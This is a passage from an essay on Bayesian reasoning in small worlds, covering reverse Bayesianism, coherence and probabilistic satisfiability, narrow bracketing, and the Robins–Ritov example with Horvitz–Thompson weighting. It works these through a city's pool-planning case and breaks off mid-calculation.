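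Formal analysis is so demanding that, according to Grant and Quiggin, people who do it usually consider fewer things than people who rely on rules of thumb. This makes it important to know when leaving things out is safe, and one case covered by Grant and Quiggin's conditions is easy to check. Suppose a homeowner in Houston is deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Let a be the money she ends up with from everything in her small model, and b the money from everything outside it. Her utility is 1 − exp(−α(a + b)), where the positive number α measures how much she dislikes risk. If a and b are independent, her expected utility is

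1 − E[exp(−αa)] × E[exp(−αb)],

where E means the average over states. Whatever b turns out to be like, she does best by making E[exp(−αa)] as small as possible, and she can do that without knowing anything about b. The small model therefore gives the right answer, and she will not regret her reasoning when she later learns what it left out.

But if the storm would also close the refinery where she works, a and b are not independent. She would lose her house and wages together, so insurance is worth more to her than the small model implies.

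### An ideal for a reasoner without limits

Someone can accept that nobody could write down a universal prior and still defend it as an ideal. One commenter on *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* sees Bayesian probability as an answer to the question "if you were logically omniscient, how should you reason?" A logically omniscient reasoner sees every consequence of their beliefs. Real people don't, so the commenter thinks they should use whatever works, including frequentist methods. The commenter compares the ideal to a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real engine can outperform. Engineers need tricks to build a working engine, but that is no reason to doubt Carnot's theory.

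Carnot's theory lets engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so an engineer who has reached 40% knows they can gain at most ten more percentage points. A planner with a small model of the pool has no similar benchmark, because nobody can calculate what the ideal reasoner would conclude about the pool.

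Unlimited computing power would not provide a prior either, because many priors are coherent. One logically omniscient reasoner could centre every θ(x) on 0.50 and another could centre every θ(x) on 0.51, without either making a logical mistake. The commenter claims that what a person knew and what they saw leave only one consistent assignment of probabilities. That claim needs what Binmore calls logical probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence supports a statement and are the same for everyone. Savage's axioms provide only subjective probabilities, which can differ between people. Binmore doubts that a workable theory of logical probability is possible, at least if each degree of belief has to be a single number.

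The ideal still gives some guidance. An ideal reasoner would not assign two different probabilities to the same event, so a planner whose models imply different probabilities for an event has a reason to look for the error. Statisticians can also try a shortcut on a toy problem small enough to solve exactly and compare its answer with the exact one.

It is harder to say what would count against the ideal. The commenter asked for an example in which a logically omniscient Bayesian, with all their knowledge in the prior, would get the wrong answer. Another commenter offered the Robins–Ritov example, in which a natural prior ignores useful information, and could not see how omniscience would help. The first replied that a Bayesian who ignores information has the wrong prior. That may be true, but if every wrong answer is blamed on the prior, no example can count against the ideal, and the ideal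 is little help in choosing a prior before the answer is known.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

Real people cannot calculate everything, and they also fail to think of everything. Applying Bayes' theorem does not reveal what they have missed. Suppose 90% of residents would use the pool, but the city has listed only two states, 60% and 30%. If nine of ten residents say yes, the probability of the 60% state rises from 0.4 to 0.995, and more interviews push it closer to 1. This happens because Bayes' theorem can move probability only between the listed states, and 60% is closer to the truth. Staff might notice that hundreds of interviews with 90% yeses would be almost impossible if the share were 60%, but that requires checking whether the model fits, which is not part of updating within it.

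Lindley recommended never giving a probability of 0 to anything logically possible, which he called Cromwell's rule. The city can follow this advice only for possibilities it has thought of. It could try to cover the rest by adding a state called "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes several proposals of this kind. But Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood for every state, so nobody can say how much the survey supports the catch-all without first saying what is in it. If the catch-all means that 90% of residents would use the pool, the probability of a particular sequence of nine yeses and one no is about 0.039. If it means 10%, the probability is about one in a billion.

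### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask how people should revise their probabilities when they discover a possibility they had missed. In their model, each state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts and two consequences make four states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, because each act could now have any of three consequences. If someone discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two, one for each possible consequence of the new act.

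Karni and Vierø give historical examples of both. After Columbus, Europeans had to add syphilis to the possible consequences of sex. The invention of sound recording gave people a new act. A third kind of discovery links a familiar act to a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not knowing that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

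The proposed rule in each case is to take the probability of the new states from all the old ones in proportion, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Before its pilot survey, the city gave the 30% state a probability of 0.6 and the 60% state 0.4. Suppose someone then points out that a free water park may open next door, in which case almost nobody would use the pool. If the city gives this new state a probability of 0.1, the old states share the remaining 0.9 in the ratio of 3 to 2, so their probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36.

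Ordinary Bayesian updating does the opposite. If the city later learns that the water park is not coming, it removes the new state and divides the other two probabilities by 0.9, which brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an axiom about preferences. If two acts have the same consequences as each other in every new state, the axiom requires the person to rank them as they did before the discovery. The person's choices between such acts depend only on the relative probabilities of the old states, and before the discovery those choices determined a unique set of probabilities. Since the choices have not changed, dividing the new probabilities of the old states by their total must give the same set.

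The rule does not determine how much probability the new states should get. The pilot survey raised the expected utility of building to about 68. If building next to a water park has a utility of −150, the city should still build if the probability of the water park is below about 0.31, and should not if it is above. The city has to get that probability from somewhere other than the rule. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. The comparison is fair, but people who use the rule have to choose new prior probabilities every time they think of a new possibility. One attraction of the universal prior was that they would never have to do that again.

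Binmore proposes giving each new event a lower and an upper probability, the tightest limits that the old probabilities put on it. For example, if an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and 2/3. Binmore would evaluate a bet on white using a weighted average of the two limits. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to choose the weights.

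### When a new idea is evidence about old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a woman tells her partner that she will be working late. The partner then sees her going into their best friend's house and concludes that she and the friend are having an affair. Someone else suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the partner had never considered. The partner now finds an affair less probable relative to an ordinary warm friendship.

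The example is less damaging if the rule applies only to complete states. Suppose the partner first gives an affair a probability of 0.9 and friendship without a party 0.1, then gives a new state, friendship with a party, 0.5. The rule keeps the ratio of the first two probabilities at 9 to 1, so they fall to 0.45 and 0.05. Friendship now has a total probability of 0.55, more than an affair, because the new state is a kind of friendship. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's setting, where the new states that come with a new consequence are always incompatible with the old ones, but they disagree with people who apply it more widely.

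Another of their examples is a problem for reverse Bayesianism even with complete states, because the discovery only divides up the old states. A filmgoer does not know whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and thinks each equally likely. The film will be in French or German, and the filmgoer, who speaks both badly, realises that the language's difficulty matters. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the probability of easy language is 0.8, and the probability of a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, but reverse Bayesianism requires it to stay at 0.5.

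A defender of the rule might say that the filmgoer already knew what the owner was like and was only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty, which was new. Another defence divides the change into two steps. The filmgoer first becomes aware of language difficulty and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes them. But it is hard to say what the filmgoer learns in the second step, and Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step defence an artificial way to save the rule.

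Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the change into a first stage, in which people revise the set of possibilities they can think about, and a second, in which they extend their beliefs to cover the revised set. Roussos argues that similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

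Economists have loosened the rule in other ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some of the old states as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) considers a person who is not completely confident in their prior and has others they could use instead. When this person becomes aware of something new, they update all these priors by reverse Bayesianism, along with their confidence in each, and then use the one they are now most confident in. If that is a different prior from before, they will not look like a reverse Bayesian, even though they followed the rule at every step.

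Keeping the old ratios is a sensible default when a new possibility is unrelated to the old ones. The person still has to judge whether it is unrelated, and neither a universal prior nor a small model that lacked the possibility contains that judgement.

### Learning with a limited memory

Even people who have listed every possibility may be unable to keep track of the evidence for all of them. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) studies a person trying to find out which of N states is true. The person's memory is a finite automaton with only M possible settings. Each new piece of evidence can move the memory to another setting, and the person's decision depends only on the current one. Leung calls a world small if it is simple compared with the person's memory and big if it is complex, so the same problem can be small for one person and big for another.

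Leung finds that in a very small world, the best way to learn is nearly Bayesian. As the world gets bigger, it moves further from Bayesian learning and can involve ignoring some states altogether.

A simple version of the pool survey shows how ignoring a state can help. Suppose the share of residents who would use the pool is 40%, 50% or 60%, each with probability 1/3. The planner's only record is a dial with three positions, which stand for guesses of 40%, 50% and 60%. Each yes turns the dial up one position and each no turns it down one, unless it is already at that end. In the long run, the planner will be right about 43% of the time. If the planner instead makes the dial rarely leave either end, it will spend almost no time in the middle. The planner will then be almost always wrong when the true share is 50%, but right about 46% of the time overall. With 21 positions, ignoring 50% no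 longer helps. A planner with a well-designed dial can distinguish all three shares and be right about 85% of the time, while one who ignores 50% can be right at most 67% of the time.

Leung's model also allows permanent disagreement. Suppose a colleague with the same kind of three-position dial starts with a probability of 0.2 for a 40% share and 0.4 each for 50% and 60%. The colleague does best to ignore 40% and use the ends of the dial for 50% and 60%. If the true share is 50%, the colleague will say so about 60% of the time and the planner never will, even if they hear the same million interviews. Two ordinary Bayesians who started with these priors and heard the same interviews would soon agree.

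This is more useful to a defender of an ideal prior than the Carnot comparison, because it shows how a limited reasoner should depart from the ideal. But the planner needs a prior over all three shares to work out which dial is best, and the calculation is much too complicated for a three-position memory. So someone with more resources has to design the dial, and for that person the problem is a small world.

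In *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) shows how a Bayesian with only fragmentary information about their situation could use it to justify each of two rules for learning from experience, without a complete description of the world. The estimate of 81/102 in the pool survey can be justified this way, because it needs only the number of yeses and a prior on the share.

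Huttegger warns that a rule justified in this way may not be rational in a larger context. Suppose 48 of the first 50 residents said yes during a heatwave, and 32 of the next 50 said yes in November. The estimate is still 81/102, but a planner who needs to know how many people would use the pool in winter should not rely on it. Huttegger connects this problem with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, which allows people to revise their probabilities rationally without becoming certain of any new fact. A planner who realises that the weather matters could do this, even if no earlier prior had accounted for that possibility.

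## When beliefs and choices from separate problems fit together

A planner who builds a new model for each problem collects probabilities from many models, and these are coherent only if at least one joint distribution agrees with all of them. The planner doesn't have to write that distribution down, because De Finetti proved that a person who assigns coherent probabilities to a few events can leave the rest open and still assign them coherent probabilities later.

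### Extending a few probabilities to more

Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.7 to A, that the builders finish the pool within budget, and 0.6 to B, that ticket sales cover its running costs. Let p be the probability of both. Then A happens without B with probability 0.7 − p, B happens without A with probability 0.6 − p, and neither happens with probability p − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so p must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Any value in that range is coherent.

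Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) state the general theorem in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. Given coherent probabilities for any set of events, the probabilities that someone could coherently give to one further event form a non-empty closed interval. Whichever value the person picks from it, the larger set of probabilities is also coherent, so the theorem applies again to the next event, and a coherent person never reaches a question that has no coherent answer.

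Often the interval is enough to make the decision. If the pool gains the city 100 units of utility when A and B both happen and loses it 25 otherwise, building is worthwhile when p is above 0.2, and the planner knows that p is at least 0.3. If the possible loss is 100, building is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5, and the planner has to think harder about how A and B are related.

De Finetti did not regard the interval as a new kind of probability. He and Savage compared it to the area of a triangle when someone knows only the lengths of its longest and shortest sides. The area could be anything within a range, but the triangle still has a definite area.

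The planner has to extend the probabilities one event at a time. Taken alone, the probability that A and B both occur can be as high as 0.6, and the probability that A occurs without B can be as high as 0.4, but the two must add up to 0.7. If two colleagues start with the same coherent probabilities and each sets one of these values without consulting the other, both can choose permissible values and still contradict each other.

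### Three sensible models with no joint distribution

Suppose the city may build pools in three neighbourhoods, Northside, Eastside and Westside. An analyst who considers only Northside and Eastside sees them as rivals and gives a probability of 0.9 to exactly one of them getting a pool, split equally between the two. The remaining 0.1 is split equally between both getting a pool and neither getting one. There is nothing wrong with this model. The analyst later builds the same model for each of the other two pairs.

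Each neighbourhood either gets a pool or doesn't, so at least two of the three must have the same result. This means at most two of the three pairs can differ. For each pair, a bookmaker can sell the analyst a ticket that pays $1 if the pair differs. At 90 cents each, the three tickets cost $2.70 and pay at most $2, so the analyst loses at least 70 cents.

This clash is harder to notice than the earlier one, in which two models assigned different probabilities to the same statement. Here every model assigns each neighbourhood a 0.5 probability of getting a pool, so any two models have the same probability for the neighbourhood they share. A statistician who picks a new prior for each quantity can have the same problem.

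By de Finetti's theorem, once the analyst had accepted the first two models, they could coherently give the third pair, Northside and Westside, any probability of differing from 0 to 0.2, but not 0.9. Northside and Westside differ only if exactly one of the other two pairs does. Each of those pairs differs with probability 0.9, so both differ with probability at least 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2 for exactly one.

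With only the first two models, agreement about Eastside would guarantee that a joint distribution exists. We could build one by drawing Eastside's result first and then, given that result, drawing Northside's from one model and Westside's from the other. The third model closes a loop, so agreement between neighbouring models no longer guarantees a joint distribution.

Intuition is a poor guide to whether judgements fit together. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60% of patients. These claims are inconsistent, although they sound plausible together. If every patient had at least two of the genes, the three percentages would add up to at least 200, but they add up to 180.

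Finger also gives an example of consistent reports that sound contradictory. One observer of an ant colony reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry pieces of leaves. A second reports that at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves. The last observer reports that at most 15% have mandibles. All three are right if 70% of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles, 20% have neither feature, 5% have both and 5% have only mandibles.

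### The cost of checking

There is a mechanical test for coherence. The analyst lists every joint state, meaning every combination of answers to all the questions, and looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and could be the states' probabilities. For each event to which the analyst has given a probability, the weights of the states in which it happens must add up to that probability. Finding such weights is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which all the conditions are linear equations or inequalities. Lad, Dickey and Rahman put de Finetti's theorem in this form in *The fundamental theorem of prevision* and extend it to people who state only bounds on their probabilities.

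The three neighbourhoods have eight joint states. In two of them, all three neighbourhoods get a pool or none does, so no pair differs. In each of the other six, exactly two pairs differ. Adding the three equations for the pairs therefore counts each state's weight either twice or not at all, so the left side is at most 2. The right side is 2.7, so the equations have no solution.

The difficulty is that the number of joint states doubles with each extra yes-or-no question. Computer scientists call the test probabilistic satisfiability, and Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it is NP-complete. A fast method that worked in every case would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other notoriously hard problems. The test remains NP-complete even if each judgement involves at most two basic statements, a case that is easy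 when every statement is simply true or false.

A timetable shows why it can be hard to check whether beliefs are coherent. Suppose the new pool will offer 50 swimming classes, each in the morning, afternoon or evening. The planner gives each class a probability of 1/3 for each time and is certain that classes with the same teacher will not meet at the same time. If some timetable avoids every clash, these beliefs are coherent, because the planner can make two more timetables by rotating the three times of day and give each of the three a probability of 1/3. If no timetable avoids every clash, the beliefs are incoherent. The planner therefore has to find out whether a timetable without clashes exists. When classes can have several teachers, this is the problem of colouring a graph with three colours, which Georgakopoulos and colleagues used in their proof.

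Confirming that beliefs are coherent is much easier once someone has found a suitable joint distribution. If any distribution agrees with 30 stated probabilities, then one exists that gives positive weight to at most 31 joint states, even if there are a million possible states. Anyone can check a list of 31 states by adding up their weights. Finger describes a method for finding such a list that starts with a few states and adds others only when they help, but each search for a helpful state can itself be hard.

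Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast way to test judgements about pairs of statements when the links between the statements contain no loops. A claim that two events are independent, for example, makes the test harder because it involves multiplying unknown probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, according to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), which reviews these results.

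Extending beliefs one question at a time doesn't avoid this difficulty. The endpoints of the interval for a new event are the smallest and largest probabilities it can have under any joint distribution consistent with the planner's existing beliefs, and finding them is again an optimization over all the joint states. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a coherent answer exists, but the planner may be unable to compute it.

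### When a decision can stand alone

A person with coherent probabilities can still lose by making decisions separately. It is safe to cut one problem loose from another if three conditions hold:

- Utility adds across the problems, so the result of one does not change how much the result of the other matters.
- The unknowns in one problem are independent of the unknowns in the other.
- No choice in one problem changes the options or the information available in the other.

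To see why, let a₁ and s₁ be the act and state in the first problem, and a₂ and s₂ those in the second. If utility adds, the expected total is

E[u₁(a₁, s₁) + u₂(a₂, s₂)] = E[u₁(a₁, s₁)] + E[u₂(a₂, s₂)].

Each act affects only its own term, so the best pair of acts consists of the best act in each problem.

This equation holds even if s₁ and s₂ are related, and the planner can still choose the two acts separately. But when they are related, the planner has to use all the evidence in both problems. For example, if the pool survey shows that many young families live in the city, the planner should use that information when deciding whether to build a playground.

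The third condition fails if the pool would take the playground's land. It also fails when an act produces useful information. Suppose conducting a survey would reduce utility by 3 units but improve the pool and playground decisions by 2 units each, on average. Neither department would conduct it for its own decision alone, although the city would gain 1 unit overall.

Additive utility is a strong assumption about money, because someone who can afford to lose $10,000 once may not be able to afford to lose it twice. The homeowner deciding about flood insurance did not need additive utility, because her exponential utility let her ignore independent gains and losses from outside her model. Economists call her attitude constant absolute risk aversion, which means she would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich she was.

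Even she can lose money if she values two related gambles separately. Suppose she holds one ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. She dislikes risk, so she values each ticket alone at $45 and sells each for $46. She ends up with $92, although the two tickets together were certain to pay $100. Her probabilities for heads and tails are both 1/2, so nothing is wrong with her beliefs.

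*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) calls a person who evaluates each decision separately a narrow bracketer, and restates de Finetti's betting theorem in these terms. A narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral can face a series of related gambles in which their combined choices are dominated. This means that another available combination gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given amount of money, and a higher chance of reaching some amounts.

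De Finetti and Savage used a similar loss to argue for exact probabilities. In their example, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros, a person can buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them, priced at €1, €2, and so on up to €100, pay €100 if an event happens. The other hundred have the same prices and pay €100 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on it and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone who says only that the probability is between 0.53 and 0.73, and buys only tickets that look favourable throughout that range, buys the 53 cheapest on it and the 27 cheapest against it. The second person ends up with €90 less than the first whether or not the event happens.

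Vicig and Seidenfeld rightly object to this second person's way of choosing, which they call "seemingly myopic". The 20 tickets the person doesn't buy cost €910 together and are certain to return €1,000, so even someone with no idea of the event's probability could see that the bundle is worth buying. They would miss this only if they judged each ticket separately.

### The paired gambles

The losses so far depended on related gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that people also choose dominated combinations when the gambles are independent. They asked people to make two decisions, with both choices counting:

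| First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|
| A: gain $240 for certain | C: lose $750 for certain |
| B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing |

With these large, hypothetical amounts, 73% of participants chose A and D. In a version with small amounts of real money, 60% did. But A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C together give the same chances with an extra $10 in either case, so a gain of $250 or a loss of $750.

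Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory explains the pattern. People tend to avoid risk when they might gain and seek it when they might lose, so A and D are each attractive on their own. Both decisions were on the same sheet of paper, but most people did not combine them.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They divided the amounts by 100 and changed dollars to pounds. When the money was real, 28% chose A and D, compared with 34% when it was hypothetical, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With hypothetical amounts of up to £1,000, the share rose to 54%. Another group played for the same real stakes but saw the four combinations already added up, and nobody in it chose A and D.

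They also surveyed the general US population, and 66% of respondents chose A and D when the decisions were presented separately, compared with 6% when shown the combinations. The researchers estimated from a statistical model of all the survey choices that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of decisions, assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk. The comparison between the two presentations does not depend on this assumption and is more convincing.

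Separate decisions cannot account for every dominated choice in the survey. In another problem, people first chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They then chose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. Taking the first gamble and accepting the certain loss gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Half of the people who decided separately chose the worse combination, but so did 29% of those who were shown the combined outcomes. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this result.

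### How much a separate decision can cost

People who do not seek risk can also make this mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove a more general result using the risk premium, which is the average payoff of a gamble minus the certain amount that the person considers equally good. If adding a fixed sum to every payoff changes someone's risk premium for a gamble, then there are two independent two-option decisions in which that person will choose a dominated combination if they decide separately. The guaranteed loss can be any amount smaller than the change in the premium.

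For example, suppose a cautious investor considers an even chance of $0 or $1,000 as good as a certain $400. The average payoff is $500, so the risk premium is $100. Subtracting $1,000 from each payoff gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The investor considers this as good as a certain loss of $520, so the risk premium is only $20, and they are less averse to this risk than to the first.

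The investor now chooses between a certain gain of $410 and the first gamble, and also between a certain loss of $530 and the second gamble. Deciding separately, they take the certain $410 and the second gamble, which together give an even chance of losing $590 or gaining $410. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of losing $530 or gaining $470, which is $60 better in either case. The investor lost the $60 by paying $90 to avoid a risk in one decision and then accepting the same risk in the other to save $30.

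Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion have premiums that never change in this way. They also never choose dominated combinations when the gambles are independent. But Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion does not describe real people best. For most of the utility functions economists use instead, the possible loss from a single pair of decisions grows without limit as the stakes increase. Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that even a slight tendency to bracket narrowly can lead to a dominated choice, so partly taking the combined result into account does not remove the problem.

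These theorems prove that some pairs of decisions turn out badly when made separately, but they don't show that people meet such pairs often. A city that makes hundreds of different decisions has many chances to meet one, and a single such pair makes its overall combination of choices dominated. One remedy is to consider decisions together before choosing, which worked well in the laboratory with two decisions and four combinations. With 20 two-option decisions there are over a million combinations, so the city still has to judge which problems to consider together.

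### Several small worlds side by side

A planner may also need several models of one decision. *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds* (French, 2022) addresses deep uncertainty, in which experts and decision makers cannot agree on some of the probabilities that a Bayesian model needs. Trying all the plausible values may then show that almost any strategy could be best. In scenario-focused decision analysis, planners instead describe a few possible futures and analyse the decision separately in each.

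French's axioms extend the Bayesian approach to this arrangement. Each scenario becomes a small world in which the decision maker's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by probabilities and utilities. The decision maker can rank the acts by expected utility within each scenario without deciding how probable the scenarios are. But the analysis then produces several rankings, and the decision maker still has to choose one act.

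Suppose the city's experts cannot agree on whether a large factory will open nearby. The planner makes a separate model for each possibility and calculates these expected utilities:

| | Factory opens | Factory does not open |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new pool | 68 | −50 |
| Renovate the old pool | 40 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Renovating is better than doing nothing in both scenarios, so the city can rule out doing nothing. But building is best if the factory opens, and renovating is best if it doesn't. The city cannot choose between building and renovating by counting the scenarios that favour each, because the planner could change the count by splitting either scenario in two.

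The planner can calculate that building is better overall if the probability of the factory opening is above 60/88, or about 0.68. If every expert's estimate is below 0.6, they can agree not to build without agreeing on the probability. If their estimates range from 0.3 to 0.9, the city learns only that they disagree about whether the probability is above 0.68.

Even to calculate the break-even probability of 0.68, the planner needs to know how much a given improvement is worth in one scenario relative to the other, which the separate models do not provide. Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, halving every number in the second column changes no choice within that scenario, but it lowers the break-even probability to 0.52. Jones had the same problem when a car was worth twice as much to him after his employer moved.

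In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2025) disagrees with Lindley's claim that an analysis should express all uncertainty as probability, "even though I should dearly like it to be true". French remains a Bayesian, but argues that numbers exist only inside our models, so nobody can quantify the judgement that a model matches the world well enough. People must still decide when an analysis is good enough to act on, and French wants them to report the uncertainties it left out. The city's planner would then give the council both columns of the table, along with the reasons for thinking the factory will or will not open, and let the council decide which column matters more.

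## The Robins–Ritov example with numbers

Answers calculated from a single joint prior can be wrong even though they are always consistent with one another. In Robins and Ritov's example, natural priors over an unknown with very many components give a precise but badly mistaken estimate of one simple quantity. A prior-free formula that survey statisticians have used since 1952 estimates the same quantity well.

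### The model

The model describes each of n units by three random quantities:

- X, the unit's features, drawn uniformly from the population.
- Y, the outcome, which is 1 or 0.
- R, which is 1 if someone records the outcome and 0 if not.

The sampling probability π(x) is the chance that R = 1 for a unit with features x. The investigator chooses π and so knows it exactly. As before, θ(x) is the unknown chance that Y = 1 for such a unit, and the goal is to estimate its average, ψ.

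The model has two assumptions. First, π(x) is never below some known positive number δ, so no kind of unit is almost impossible to record. Second, R and Y are independent given X, so units with the same features are equally likely to be recorded whether or not Y = 1. Robins and Wasserman think of Y as expensive to measure, so the investigator flips a biased coin for each unit to decide whether to pay for a measurement. In their version, X is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and they suggest imagining d = 100,000 and n = 1,000.

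With a small change, the pool survey fits the Robins–Ritov example. Suppose staff draw 1,000 residents at random from a register that lists everyone's features. As before, there are about a million equally common kinds of resident, or strata. Interviews take place at home and travel is expensive, so a computer runs a lottery for each resident drawn to decide whether anyone visits. Half the kinds of resident live near the proposed site and have a 0.9 chance of a visit. The other half live far away and have a 0.1 chance. Unknown to the staff, θ(x) is 0.9 for every kind near the site and 0.3 for every kind far away, so ψ is 0.6.

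On average, the survey turns out like this:

| | Near | Far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents drawn | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Interviewed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Would use the pool | 405 | 15 | 420 |

Of the 500 people interviewed, 84% say yes. The figure is too high because staff are most likely to visit the people who are most likely to want the pool.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The remedy is to let each interviewed resident stand for all the similar residents whom nobody visited. Someone with a 0.1 chance of a visit counts as ten people, and someone with a 0.9 chance counts as 1.11. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the yeses with these weights and divides by the number of residents drawn:

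ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

In the table, the 405 nearby yeses count as 405/0.9 = 450 and the 15 distant ones as 15/0.1 = 150. The total is 600 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 0.6.

This is no accident of the numbers. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated surveys equals the truth, and Ritov and colleagues prove that this one is unbiased in two lines:

E[RY/π(X)] = E[E(R | X) E(Y | X) / π(X)]

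= E[π(X)θ(X)/π(X)] = E[θ(X)] = ψ.

The first line uses the independence of R and Y given X. The second replaces the two inner averages with π(X) and θ(X), and π cancels. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of θ, which could vary arbitrarily from one kind of resident to the next.

The spread of the estimates is almost as easy to calculate. Since R and Y are always 0 or 1, squaring them changes nothing, and the average of (RY/π(X))² is the average of θ(x)/π(x). Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, give the resulting variance as

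(1/n) × {average of θ(x)/π(x) − ψ²}.

In the pool survey, θ/π is 1 for half the kinds and 3 for the other half, so the average is 2. The variance is (2 − 0.36)/1,000 = 0.00164, so the standard error is √0.00164, or about 0.04.

### What the guaranteed interval is worth

Each resident contributes something between 0 and 1/δ to the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Robins and Wasserman use it to construct an interval, ψ̂ ± ε, that contains ψ with probability at least 1 − α, where

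ε = √[log(2/α) / (2nδ²)]

and the logarithm is natural. The guarantee applies to every possible θ at the actual sample size, and ε shrinks at the root-n rate. By Robins and Ritov's theorem, an estimator that ignores π cannot even be uniformly consistent.

However, the interval is too wide to be much use to the city. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, log(2/α) is 3.69 and 2nδ² is 20, so ε = √0.184, or about 0.43. An estimate of 0.6 then comes with an interval from 0.17 to 1.03, so the council learns only that more than 17% of residents would use the pool. Staff would have to draw about 74,000 residents to reduce ε to 0.05.

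Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide interval because it allows for the worst case, in which every contribution is either 0 or 10. Most of the yeses in the pool survey contribute only 1.11. The usual approximate interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 0.52 to 0.68. Staff can calculate it from the observed spread of the contributions, without knowing θ, but its coverage is not guaranteed at n = 1,000. The approximation can fail when a few rare, heavily weighted residents dominate the total, because a sample may contain none of them.

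### How the sampling probabilities leave the likelihood

A Bayesian starts from the likelihood. One resident contributes

π(X)ᴿ (1 − π(X))¹⁻ᴿ × θ(X)ᴿʸ (1 − θ(X))ᴿ⁽¹⁻ʸ⁾,

where the raised y stands for Y. If a nearby resident gets a visit and says yes, this is 0.9 × θ(x). If a distant resident gets a visit and says no, it is 0.1 × (1 − θ(x)). For a distant resident who gets no visit, it is just 0.9, with no θ in it at all.

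The likelihood for the whole survey is the product of 1,000 such terms. The factors of 0.9 and 0.1 that come from π are the same whatever θ is, so they disappear when the statistician rescales the posterior to add up to 1, as the constants 210 and 84 did for the two ways of stopping the pilot survey. What remains is

L(θ) ∝ Π θ(Xᵢ)^Yᵢ (1 − θ(Xᵢ))^(1 − Yᵢ),

where the product runs over the interviewed residents only.

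If the prior for θ does not involve π, then neither does the posterior. Ritov and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with such a prior would do the same calculation if π were unknown. The 500 residents whom nobody visited also drop out of the calculation, although the staff know all their features. Some Bayesians bring π into the answer by choosing a prior that links θ(x) to π(x). The two priors below do not include such a link.

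### Independent flat priors

Suppose first that the statistician keeps the independent uniform priors from the earlier pool survey, which give each θ(x) a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12.

The 500 interviews probably reach 500 different kinds of resident, and an occasional repeat would make almost no difference. One yes raises the mean for that kind to 2/3, and one no lowers it to 1/3. The other 999,500 kinds keep their prior mean. The posterior mean of ψ is therefore

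(420 × 2/3 + 80 × 1/3 + 999,500 × 1/2) / 1,000,000 = 0.50006.

A single answer also reduces the variance for its kind from 1/12 to 1/18. The values remain independent, so the variance of their average is

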